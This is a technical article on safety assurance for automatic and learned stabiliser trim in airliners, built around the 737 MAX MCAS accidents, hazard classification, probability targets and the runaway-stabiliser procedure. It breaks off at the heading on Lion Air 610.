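# Safety assurance for automatic and learned stabiliser trim in aircraft

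## Stabiliser trim and the automation that moves it

Stabiliser trim is the adjustment of an aircraft's horizontal tail so that the aircraft holds its speed and attitude without any force on the controls. On most airliners a motor makes the adjustment, and a computer commands that motor for much of a flight. Safety assurance means showing, before the aircraft enters service and for as long as it flies, that the computer will not move the tail further or faster than the crew can handle. The subject became widely known through MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System of the Boeing 737 MAX, which trimmed two aircraft nose-down in response to false sensor readings before they crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS followed rules written by engineers, but researchers also build controllers that learn from data or simulation, and the usual assurance methods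 suit these less well.

### Elevator, stabiliser and mistrim

The horizontal tail of a typical airliner has two moving parts. The stabiliser, the large surface at the front, pivots slowly as a whole through a limited range (about 17 degrees on the 737 MAX). The elevator is a flap hinged behind it, which the pilot moves with the control column or sidestick and which responds almost at once. Both surfaces pitch the nose up or down by changing the lift on the tail. A modest change is enough because the tail sits far behind the centre of gravity.

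Pilots use the elevator for quick actions, such as lifting the nose at take-off or correcting for a gust. The stabiliser compensates for slow changes in balance as fuel burns off, the flaps extend or the speed changes. When the stabiliser is at the right angle, the elevator can rest near neutral, which leaves most of its travel free in both directions.

Mistrim is the difference, in degrees, between the stabiliser's actual angle and the angle that would balance the aircraft. The pilot feels it as a steady pull or push on the column, and if the pilot lets go, the nose drops or rises. A small mistrim is routine and quick to correct, but a large one is exhausting to hold. US airworthiness rules for airliners cap the pitch force in handling tests at 75 pounds for a short effort with two hands and 10 pounds for a long one. On the 737, hydraulic actuators move the elevator, so a feel computer creates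 an artificial force on the column, based on airspeed and stabiliser position. The same mistrim is therefore heavier to hold at high speed.

### The trim controls of the 737

A single electric motor drives the 737's stabiliser. Large trim wheels on either side of the centre console are linked to the same mechanism and turn whenever the stabiliser moves. Their motion shows the pilots that trim is running. The pilots can also grip a wheel to stop the movement, or crank it by hand when the motor has no power.

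In normal manual flight, the pilot trims with thumb switches on the control wheel. Satcom Guru (2018), a blog by an engineer who had worked at Boeing, describes the switch circuit in an analysis it labels unofficial. The switches supply both a direction command and the power to act on it, and the motor runs only when it receives both. One stuck contact should therefore not be enough to cause a runaway stabiliser, which is uncommanded movement that continues until something stops it.

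Two further devices can interrupt the trim. The column cutout is a set of switches that open when the pilot moves the column against the trim, so pulling back, the pilot's natural reaction to a nose-down movement, stops it. The cutout switches on the centre console are the last electrical means of stopping the trim, and their layout changed between generations of the aircraft. Satcom Guru describes the older arrangement, in which one switch isolates the automatic commands and the other removes power from the motor. On the MAX, either switch removes power from the motor, so a crew that cuts out a faulty automatic function also loses the thumb switches and can trim only with the wheel.

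According to Satcom Guru, the pilot's electric trim command passes through three hardware stages where it can be stopped. By contrast, an automatic speed-trim command goes from one processor in one flight control computer to the motor, and software determines what happens when the pilot pulls the other way. Satcom Guru assumed that MCAS worked the same way.

### How much elevator a mistrim costs

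An aircraft holds a steady pitch attitude when the moments turning its nose up and down cancel. Engineers write each moment as a coefficient, a number from which they have divided out air density, speed and wing size. For small angles the balance is close to a straight sum:

Cm0 + Cm_alpha·alpha + Cm_ih·ih + Cm_de·de = 0

Here alpha is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. ih is the stabiliser's angle, positive with the front edge up, and de is the elevator's angle, positive with the rear edge down. Cm0 is the moment when all three angles are zero, and each of the other coefficients is the change in moment per degree of its angle. A positive moment raises the nose. Tilting the stabiliser's front edge up, or the elevator's rear edge down, adds lift at the tail and pushes the nose down, so Cm_ih and Cm_de are both negative.

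Now let the stabiliser of a balanced aircraft move by some amount, the mistrim. To stay on the same path at the same speed the wing must produce the same lift, which means that alpha has to stay practically where it was. The first two terms of the sum then do not change, and the changes in the other two have to cancel:

Cm_ih × mistrim + Cm_de × (change in elevator) = 0

change in elevator = −k × mistrim, with k = Cm_ih/Cm_de

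The ratio k is the number of degrees of elevator needed to offset one degree of stabiliser. It is greater than one because the stabiliser turns the whole tail, while the elevator turns only the rear part. If k is 2.5, a round figure for illustration and not a value for the 737, a nose-down mistrim of 2.5 degrees takes 6.25 degrees of elevator, rear edge up, and the pilot has to keep pulling to hold it there. A mistrim of 5 degrees takes 12.5 degrees of elevator. The elevator's travel is limited, so offsetting the mistrim leaves less of it for raising the nose.

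The calculation is approximate. Each degree of elevator has less effect at large deflections, and at speeds where shock waves form over the tail, so countering a large mistrim tends to take more elevator than the formula gives. The pilot's effort also depends on speed, although k does not. For example, six degrees of elevator may be easy to hold at 200 knots and very hard at 300.

### Functions that trim without the pilot

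Five kinds of automatic function trim airliners in pitch, and no single aircraft has all of them.

Autopilot trim is the most familiar form of automatic stabiliser trim. The autopilot controls pitch with the elevator, and when it has to hold the elevator away from neutral for some time, it moves the stabiliser to take over the load. Otherwise, the pilot would have to counter the whole mistrim at once when disconnecting the autopilot.

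Speed trim works on the 737 when the autopilot is off. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the 737 MAX, FAA (2020), explains that it is meant to give the pilot a clear push or pull on the column whenever the aircraft flies faster or slower than its trimmed speed, as the certification rules require. Satcom Guru points out that if a 737 slows down in manual flight, speed trim moves the stabiliser nose-down, but if it slows down on autopilot, the autopilot moves it nose-up. Both movements are correct, because the autopilot is holding a height, which takes a higher angle of attack at a lower speed, while speed trim is pushing the aircraft back towards the speed it has lost. A pilot watching the trim wheel therefore needs to know which function is moving it to judge whether the direction is right.

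Mach trim counters a nose-down tendency that appears near the speed of sound, as the centre of lift moves back along the wing. On some aircraft it moves the stabiliser, but on the 737 it moves the elevator.

Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick inputs, commonly have autotrim. On Airbus types in their normal mode, the pilot commands a manoeuvre with the sidestick, the computers move the elevator to produce it, and autotrim then moves the stabiliser until the elevator is back near neutral. The pilot does not trim in ordinary flight. The sidestick does not get heavier when the stabiliser is in the wrong place, so the pilot lacks the cue that a 737 pilot would have.

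MCAS is part of the 737's speed trim system, but its purpose is to change how heavy the control column feels. The MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and further forward on the wing. Close to a stall or in a tight turn, they make the column feel lighter than the rules allow. In those conditions, while the pilot is deliberately holding the nose up, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down so that the pilot has to pull harder.

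### The original MCAS rule

The MCAS of the first 737 MAX aircraft shows well what a fixed-rule function is, because the whole of its behaviour fits into a few lines. Put together from the FAA's review and the published system descriptions, the rule ran as follows:

1. Be ready to act only when the autopilot is off and the flaps are fully up.
2. Act when the angle of attack, as measured by one sensor, exceeds a threshold that depends on Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound).
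3. Move the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, by an amount that depends on Mach number and angle of attack and is at most 2.5 degrees, at low speed.
4. Stop if the pilot uses the thumb switches. Five seconds after the pilot releases them, if the measured angle is still too high, go back to step 3.
5. When the measured angle has fallen far enough, take the movement out again and reset.

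One full MCAS command at low speed lasted a little over nine seconds. During that time, pulling back on the column did not stop the trim as it usually would. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the column cutout for backward movement while MCAS was active. Satcom Guru had worked out that reason within weeks of the first accident, and expected it to affect a crew badly, surprising them first when the trim moved and again when pulling back failed to stop it.

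In the FAA's account, when a sensor was stuck at a high value, MCAS made one command and made another only after the pilot had trimmed and released the switch. A tap of any length was enough. The designers had assumed that a pilot who started trimming would continue until the aircraft was back in balance, so each new command would start from a balanced aircraft. The blog was less accurate about the repetition. It described MCAS as trimming for about ten seconds, pausing, and continuing by itself to the end of the stabiliser's travel.

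Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its position, so the mistrim grew with every command unless the pilot trimmed back the full amount. Suppose that every command is the full 2.5 degrees, that the pilot takes out one degree after each, and that the balanced position stays the same. The mistrim reaches 2.5 degrees after the first command, 4 after the second and 5.5 after the third, if the stabiliser has that much travel left. If each degree of mistrim takes 2.5 degrees of elevator to counter (k = 2.5), the pilot needs 6.25, then 10, then 13.75 degrees of elevator to hold the nose where it was. The three commands and the two waits between them take about 38 seconds, plus the time the pilot spends trimming. The FAA found that repeated commands of this kind produced a mistrim that the crews could not counter with the elevator alone.

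All of this follows from the five lines above and some arithmetic. Anyone with the rule in front of them could have worked out on paper what it would do with a sensor stuck high. The main advantage of a written rule for assurance is that people can check it this way, though this helps only if somebody does the check.

### Fixed-rule, learned and adaptive functions

Engineers specify the triggers and outputs of a fixed-rule function, but its behaviour can still vary a good deal. For example, MCAS moved the stabiliser less at higher speeds, where the stabiliser is more effective, but the relation between speed and movement was set in advance and did not change in service.

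A learned function for the same task would also aim to make the column heavier near the stall. Engineers would choose its inputs, such as angle of attack, Mach number and flap position, and collect data from many manoeuvres in a simulator or in flight tests. A training program would then adjust the parameters of a neural network until its trim commands produced the column forces the engineers wanted. They would freeze the parameters before installing the network. After that the function no longer changes, and the same inputs ordinarily give the same command, although people sometimes wrongly assume that a learned function is unpredictable in this respect.

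The learned version has no equivalent of the five-line list. If training had produced something like MCAS's repeated activation, engineers could not read it in the network and would have to find it by testing or mathematical analysis. If the sensor stuck high, the network's response would depend largely on whether the training runs had included such a fault. If they had not, the command would be an extrapolation, which might or might not be harmless. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw write in *ML meets aerospace*, a study of certification published in November 2024, that existing aviation standards do not apply directly to machine learning, partly because the standards expect written requirements, whereas a learned system's behaviour is specified by data.

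An adaptive function keeps changing its own parameters in flight. Given the trim task, it might compare the aircraft's actual pitch response with the expected one, estimate that ice has made the tail less effective, and command larger movements. This could help a damaged or iced-up aircraft. But if the angle-of-attack reading were false, the function might adapt to behaviour the aircraft does not have, and the wrong settings could remain after the fault cleared. If the function keeps what it has learnt between flights, two aircraft that were identical when they left the factory could trim differently a month later. Tests before delivery would then cover the initial settings and the method of adjustment, but could only put limits on the later settings.

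Engineers can make a function adaptive without machine learning by writing out in full the rule that adjusts it. A network that engineers retrain on the ground, test again and freeze before it flies is still a learned function, not an adaptive one.

A single faulty sensor could mislead any of the three. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor because of the system's architecture, and a neural network connected to the same sensor would have been vulnerable to the same false readings.

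### Whether learned functions fly airliners today

Published evidence suggests that no learned function moves the stabiliser, elevator, ailerons or rudder of a certified airliner, but that evidence is limited. Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The claim is sweeping and now two years old, but their survey of the research supports it for flight controls. Of the applications they found in some 70 papers, they rated the failure of only three as hazardous, the second most severe grade in aviation.

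*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an undated trade article in Military & Aerospace Electronics that was online in July 2026, reports that AI already supports airline operations. It describes safety-critical roles on the aircraft as still to come, probably starting with narrow functions that engineers can verify thoroughly. An overview like this could miss a single recent approval, but the trade press would probably not still describe learned flight control for airliners as a future step if a regulator had already certified it.

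## Classifying an unwanted trim movement

The safety case for a trim function, fixed-rule or learned, starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the ways the function could go wrong, work out how each would affect the aircraft and its occupants, and assign a severity to each outcome, called a failure condition. They do not need to know the cause yet. The severity determines how rare the failure has to be, how much duplicated equipment the design needs and how rigorously the developers have to work. If the severity is rated too low, all three requirements will be too lax, as happened with MCAS.

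### Severity classes and probability targets

The main US rule on the safety of airliner systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The classes and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way of complying with the rule. The last column adds the design assurance level that normally goes with each class.

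| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
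| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The limits are orders of magnitude. The FAA may accept twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one, and it asks for no calculation for a minor one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, a failure condition at the catastrophic limit would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of occurring in the fleet. One at the hazardous limit would occur about nine times, and one at the major limit about 900 times.

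For catastrophic conditions, engineers must do more than show a low enough probability. They must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The exceptions are narrow, such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. The older guidance that applied to the 737 MAX, FAA (1988), was worded more strictly. Under it, a single failure should also not significantly reduce the aircraft's capability or the crew's ability to cope.

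Failure rates suit parts that break or wear out, but not mistakes in requirements or software, which are present from the first flight and take effect whenever the right conditions arise. For complex systems, developers therefore add development assurance, a planned process of checking requirements, reviewing the design and testing the result. The design assurance level sets how demanding that process is. If an error in the trim software could be catastrophic, developers start at level A. They can sometimes justify a lower level when an independent item would also have to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen.

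Three other sections of 14 CFR apply to trim more directly. Section 25.671 covers flight controls in general, including jams. Section 25.672 covers automatic systems such as MCAS, and requires that a pilot can initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal way. Section 25.255 requires a handling test with the stabiliser out of trim by at least the distance it moves in three seconds at its normal rate. During the test, at a speed well beyond the normal maximum, the pilot must be able to pull 1.5 g with no more than 125 pounds of force.

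### Five ways for automatic trim to fail

Suppose a manufacturer proposes a function that trims in manual flight by up to 2.5 degrees per command, in either direction. The illustrative ratings below assume that the pilot responds with the column but does not trim back or use the cutout switches.

| Failure | Climb after take-off | Cruise | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves unasked | Nose drops near the ground while the crew is busy: hazardous | Column is heavy at high speed, but there is height to recover: major | Nose drops with little height left: hazardous |
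| Moves too far | Pilot holds the excess while speed and flaps change: major | Pilot holds a steady force: major | Less elevator remains for landing: major |
| Moves the wrong way | Mistrim grows when it should shrink: hazardous | Same effect, with more time to notice: major | Same effect, with little time: hazardous |
| Moves repeatedly | Mistrim outgrows the elevator: catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
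| Does not move | Pilot trims by hand: minor | Minor | Minor |

These ratings depend on the design. If the function works only with the flaps up, as MCAS did, it cannot disturb a normal final approach. If an independent device limits the function to one movement, the row for repeated movement no longer applies.

The bottom row is harder to classify if the manufacturer needs the function to meet the handling rules. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor and set a limit of 10⁻³ per hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, questions this rating. Since a minor condition needs no numerical analysis, the panel could not tell whether MCAS was reliable enough to make the aircraft comply with those rules.

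### What credit for the crew is worth

Now suppose that one false sensor reading triggers the trim movement, and that the outcome is catastrophic unless the crew responds correctly. Satcom Guru gives 10⁻⁵ per hour as the declared rate of angle-of-attack vane malfunctions, though it puts the actual rate nearer 10⁻⁷. Take the declared rate, and assume for illustration that crews fail to recover once in 100 attempts:

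10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The catastrophic limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which the design exceeds by a factor of 100. Without better equipment, the design would meet the limit only if crews failed no more than once in 10,000 times. If the vane failed at 10⁻⁷ per hour, its failure rate multiplied by the crew's would just meet the limit, but the ban on catastrophic single failures would still be an obstacle unless the FAA agreed that the crew's action could be assumed.

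In practice, engineers often give the crew credit earlier, when they choose the severity. They judge that pilots will notice and correct the movement, then rate only the remaining effect. If this changes the condition from catastrophic to major, the limit rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, so the fault may occur 10,000 times as often. This is equivalent to assuming that crews fail to correct the movement at most once in 10,000 times, but nobody has to state or defend that figure. The ban on single failures also stops applying, because the condition no longer counts as catastrophic.

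The definition of a hazardous condition includes workload so high that the crew cannot be relied on to do its tasks accurately or completely. Engineers who want to rely on the crew's response must therefore first show that the crew can still respond properly while dealing with every alarm that the same fault sets off. The arithmetic alone shows that much depends on how quickly pilots react, but the evidence on reaction times belongs with the runaway-stabiliser procedure.

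### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

Adding a second sensor reduces the probability of a catastrophe more than having a better crew does. Suppose the function trims only if two independent sensors agree, and a test before each one-hour flight confirms that both work. The chance that both fail on the same flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures even if the pilots do not intervene.

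The result is much worse if a fault can stay hidden. If the second sensor can fail without warning and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, the average chance that it has already failed is about 10⁻⁵ × 500, or 0.005. Multiplying this by the first sensor's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 50 times too high.

Hidden failures of this kind, which engineers call latent, are the main subject of the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024. It amended 25.1309 to require applicants to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Applicants must also include in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations any inspections that their safety assessment depends on. The older regulations left such inspections to industry practice.

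Several other changes address gaps between rules. The criteria of 25.1309 now apply more consistently across the aircraft's systems, many of which were largely separate when the FAA set the earlier criteria in 1970. The amended 25.671 defines the types of flight control failure and how to assess each. A new section, 25.302, requires applicants to account for the effects of system failures on the structure.

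Little of this would have changed the rating of MCAS, because the sensor faults on the accident flights were not hidden. They set off a false stall warning almost at once. The guidance issued with the rule is more relevant. Following a 2020 instruction from Congress, it emphasises that applicants should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. This makes the credit given for the crew's response easier to challenge, but the guidance does not set how much credit to give.

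### How Boeing rated MCAS

Boeing first assessed an unwanted MCAS movement in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. Satcom Guru reproduces the account from *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators. Pilots in a full-motion simulator faced an uncommanded movement in level flight and another during a wind-up turn, a tightening turn that takes the aircraft outside its normal range of conditions. Boeing rated the uncommanded movement major within the normal range and hazardous outside it.

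According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing gave three reasons for the major rating. Pilots would readily notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column. They could return to level flight with the elevator alone, or with trim. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. Boeing also assumed that pilots would immediately trim away any force on the column, and FAA flight-test guidance contained the same assumption.

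Sixty years of service with earlier aircraft gave Boeing some grounds for confidence. On those aircraft, as Satcom Guru points out, pulling the column back stopped a nose-down runaway, which left the pilot with elevator to spare. On the MAX, pulling back did not stop MCAS, so the pilot also had to use the thumb switches within the same few seconds. The earlier aircraft's service record was no evidence that pilots would do this.

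The simulator tests also omitted the false angle-of-attack reading that triggered MCAS on the accident flights. Engineers only commanded the stabiliser to move as MCAS would have moved it. The NTSB notes that the pilots therefore had no stick shaker (the vibrating column that warns of a stall) and no alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. All of these accompanied the trim movement on the accident flights. The tests measured the response to a runaway with nothing else wrong, which is easier to recognise.

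The hazardous rating outside the normal range should have limited the malfunction rate to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Boeing instead divided that limit by 10⁻³, its figure for the probability of the aircraft being outside the normal range, which raised the allowed rate to 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is looser than the 10⁻⁵ already required by the major rating, so the more severe rating had no practical effect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance for choosing flight-test cases and was not meant for calculations under 25.1309. In Satcom Guru's view, the hazardous rating would have forced Boeing to use two sensors and two hardware paths if the limit had not been relaxed in this way.

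#### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near the stall, and raised its maximum movement at those speeds to 2.5 degrees. The rating did not change. According to KNKT, as quoted by Satcom Guru, Boeing's engineers reasoned that high speed remained the critical case and that three seconds of movement at low speed would not reach the new maximum.

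At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds and 1.08 degrees in four. A full command of 2.5 degrees takes more than nine seconds. Because the hazard assessment assumed that the pilot would always stop the movement within four seconds, its result did not depend on whether MCAS had the authority to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees or 10.

Accounts differ on whether pilots tested the larger movement. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after the change. KNKT agrees in some passages, and in one it gives a simulator rating of "minor" for the low-speed case. In other passages, KNKT records that Boeing considered a low-speed simulation unnecessary and never simulated an uncommanded movement of 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version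 that had only high-speed values, although the FAA certified the aircraft with a version two revisions later.

The out-of-trim test under 25.255 did not reveal the change either. Boeing tested a mistrim of 0.6 degrees, which is three seconds of movement at the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second. Three seconds at MCAS's rate would have produced 0.81 degrees, and a complete MCAS command would have produced more than four times the tested mistrim.

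#### Why repetition did not raise the rating

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because the pilot would trim the aircraft back to balance after each activation. That conclusion fails if the pilot trims back only part of the way each time, because the condition then moves towards the catastrophic row in the table above.

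The recorder on Lion Air 610 showed more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in the last six minutes. The crew countered them, though not fully for the last few. The column force reached 103 pounds, while the handling rules allow 75 pounds for a short two-handed effort. In a simulator test after the accident, one participant found the column "too heavy" after two full commands with no trimming in between. KNKT concluded that Boeing should have reconsidered the effects of repeated commands without adequate trimming, because they increase both the crew's workload and the column force.

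A separate analysis of combined failures might have exposed the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only what it considered the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other reading falsely. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. A catastrophic double failure can be acceptable if it is rare enough. A false reading from one sensor is far more common, and MCAS made it potentially much more harmful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that studying only the worst case had hidden the dangers of the single failure.

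The panel also criticised Boeing for relying primarily on the pilot in the case of MCAS, when its own instructions called for removing a hazard first, then for design features or warnings. The panel had the impression that Boeing used hazard assessments to document finished designs rather than to shape them. It recommended that the FAA re-examine every hazard rated major that depends on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes KNKT's finding that the major rating did not require Boeing to analyse the MCAS failure more rigorously.

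### A wrong output with nothing broken

In both MAX accidents, the fixed rule worked as its designers had written it, but a faulty sensor gave it false input. Engineers can include a sensor fault in a safety calculation by assigning it a failure rate, even if they dispute the rate. A learned function can command too much nose-down trim even when the sensors are accurate and the computer works, because its training data contained few examples of the aircraft's combination of speed, flap setting and angle of attack. Since no component has broken in that case, engineers have no failure rate to use in the calculation.

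Design errors in conventional software, like those in a trained network, have no failure rates. Developers control them through the design assurance level, but much of that work is checking the software against written requirements, which a trained network largely lacks. The calculation therefore has no failure rate for the network's design errors, and design assurance, the usual substitute, is weaker for a network than for conventional software.

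Testing can supply an estimate, but more severe effects require more test hours. If a function runs for N representative hours without a dangerous output, the true hourly rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 10⁻⁵ therefore requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible in simulation. A limit of 10⁻⁹ requires three billion, or 1,000 years of flying by the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier. The test hours must also resemble real service, including the rare conditions in which the network is most likely to be wrong.

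Duplicating a frozen network helps less than duplicating a sensor, because two copies will make the same mistake whenever they receive the same inputs, while two vanes seldom fail on the same flight. Multiplying the copies' error rates, as in the two-sensor calculation, would therefore be wrong.

Engineers can still assign a severity, since a hazard assessment starts from the effect, not the cause. To be cautious, they can assume that the network may at any moment issue the worst command the surrounding equipment allows. If nothing outside the network limits the trim, they must assess a full runaway at the worst point of the flight, repeated as often as the motor permits. If a separate, simple device limits the total movement to 0.6 degrees, they assess a mistrim of 0.6 degrees and then use ordinary failure rates to estimate how often that device could fail.

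## What the runaway-stabiliser procedure assures

When Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as major, it relied on the crew to stop the movement, if necessary with the runaway-stabiliser procedure. Pilots memorise the main steps because they may have only seconds to use them. The procedure suits a trim motor that runs without stopping. But on the three 737 MAX flights where a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, the trim moved, stopped and moved again, and only one crew landed.

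### The steps before and after 2020

In the NTSB's summary of the older procedure, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle (the automatic control of engine thrust), set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and trim by hand. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which set the conditions for the MAX's return to service, includes a revised version.

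| Step | What it does physically | Change in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the column firmly | The elevator counters the mistrim, and moving the column against the trim normally interrupts it | None |
| Disengage the autopilot | Removes any trim command from the autopilot | None |
| Disengage the autothrottle | Prevents automatic thrust changes, which affect speed and pitch | Pilots also control speed with the thrust levers |
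| Trim with the thumb switches | The motor drives the stabiliser back towards balance, so the column gets lighter | Formerly "as needed", now a step of its own before cutout |
| Set both cutout switches to CUTOUT | Removes power from the motor, whatever is commanding it | None |
| If the stabiliser still moves, grasp and hold the trim wheel | Holds the stabiliser through the cables | None |
| Trim with the wheel | The cables turn the screw that tilts the stabiliser | Adds that two pilots can turn the wheel together |

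The description of when to use the checklist also changed. It formerly covered continuous uncommanded trim movement. The new wording adds movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, which covers a function that trims in bursts.

The old checklist could also end too early during an MCAS failure. If the runaway stopped after the pilot disengaged the autopilot, the procedure ended without the crew using the cutout switches. That makes sense when the autopilot is the cause. But MCAS paused for five seconds after each use of the thumb switches, so a crew checking during the pause would have seen a stationary trim wheel.

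Using the thumb switches before the cutout switches matters because cutout on the MAX also disables the thumb switches. Any mistrim at cutout then remains until a pilot winds it out by hand. An FAA emergency directive issued after the first crash mentioned this order only in a note that pilots *can* use electric trim to reduce the force on the control column before using the cutout switches. The crew in the second crash had this note and the older list of steps.

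### Four conditions for success

The procedure works only if the crew notices the movement, recognises it as a runaway, acts before the mistrim is too large, and can still move the stabiliser afterwards.

The trim wheels are large, noisy and next to the pilots' knees, but they also turn on every normal flight, so their movement alone may not alert pilots to a runaway. The voice recorder of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 picked up the sound of the wheel six times in 27 seconds shortly after take-off, before MCAS could operate. According to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian investigators' final report, the pilots were trimming normally at this stage and needed little force to hold the column.

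Recognising a runaway is harder, because speed trim moves the stabiliser by itself in manual flight, so a 737 pilot cannot treat every movement they did not command as a fault. MCAS also stopped whenever the pilot pressed a thumb switch, as a working trim system would. A motor with a stuck relay would not respond to the switch, which would be a much clearer sign of a fault.

Whether the crew responds in time depends on which action is counted as the response. Only the cutout switches stopped MCAS permanently, so a pilot could react at once by pulling back on the control column, as on older 737s, while the mistrim continued to grow.

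The procedure works only if all four conditions hold. If each held independently in 99 cases out of 100, the procedure would succeed in about 96. For it to fail only once in 10,000 cases, as Boeing's major rating implies, each condition could fail no more than once in 40,000. But the conditions are not independent. A false angle-of-attack reading starts the trim and also sets off alarms that make the trim harder to notice, and the speed and column forces that build up during the delay make the stabiliser harder to move.

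### Reaction times and the growing mistrim

FAA guidance on testing autopilot failures measures the pilot's delay from the recognition point, when an ordinary airline pilot could be expected to realise that action is needed, rather than from the fault itself. The test pilot then waits before responding, typically three seconds in cruise and one second where a pilot would be monitoring the aircraft more closely. The four seconds in Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS consisted of one for recognition and three for reaction.

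Reaction time is easier to estimate than recognition time, because a pilot who has recognised the fault knows what to do. Recognition time depends on what else is happening in the cockpit. A test pilot who is expecting a trim fault in a simulator, with no other alarms sounding, will probably recognise it far sooner than an airline pilot who is already dealing with a stall warning.

The table shows the effect of delay if the stabiliser moves at MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees a second without interruption. With the flaps up, the thumb switches move the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees a second, so removing a mistrim with them takes about a third longer than MCAS takes to create it. The last column uses an estimate from the Ethiopian investigation that moving the stabiliser 2.5 degrees takes about 40 turns of the trim wheel.

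| Time from first movement | Mistrim | Thumb-switch time to remove it | Turns of the wheel to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1.1 degrees | 5 seconds | 17 |
| 7 seconds | 1.9 degrees | 9 seconds | 30 |
| 10 seconds | 2.7 degrees | 14 seconds | 43 |
| 15 seconds | 4.1 degrees | 20 seconds | 65 |

A single MCAS command stopped at 2.5 degrees, so the last two rows describe a runaway without that limit. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the ten-second row leaves seven seconds to recognise the runaway, which is not long if the pilot must first decide whether the aircraft is stalling.

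Boeing had evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. The US House of Representatives committee that investigated the MAX reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. According to an internal Boeing document, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and slower reactions were catastrophic because they led to an overspeed that the pilot could not stop.

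MCAS's limit in 2012 was still 0.6 degrees, so the simulator result does not imply a limit of 2.7 degrees. The result shows how much the severity depended on the assumed delay, since the failure was major at four seconds and catastrophic at ten. Typical reaction times therefore give little reassurance. A safety case that relies on prompt action needs an estimate of how many crews react much more slowly than is typical, and a handful of test pilots is too small a sample to provide one.

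Boeing also assumed that pilots would trim away any column force at once. In the FAA guidance behind that assumption, quoted by the NTSB, "short-term forces are not considered to exist for any significant duration." The assumption was reasonable for a pilot with working electric trim, but it did not fit a procedure that removes electric trim partway through.

### The procedure on three flights

#### The Lion Air flight that landed

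On 28 October 2018, the evening before the first accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the entire flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed nose-up, and the sequence repeated several times before they realised the aircraft was trimming by itself.

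The captain set the cutout switches to CUTOUT. When he restored the power, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the trim out again. The crew worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed manually with the wheel for the rest of the flight.

This is the best evidence that the procedure could defeat MCAS, but the crew's response was far from the one Boeing had assumed. They used the cutout switches only after MCAS had activated several times. Until then, they kept control by trimming back after each activation, which probably also kept the stabiliser close enough to balance for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was travelling as a passenger.

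After landing, the captain told an engineer that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for the elevator feel system had come on. The next crew did not learn from the aircraft's records that the stabiliser had run away or that the cutout switches had stopped it.

#### Lion Air 610

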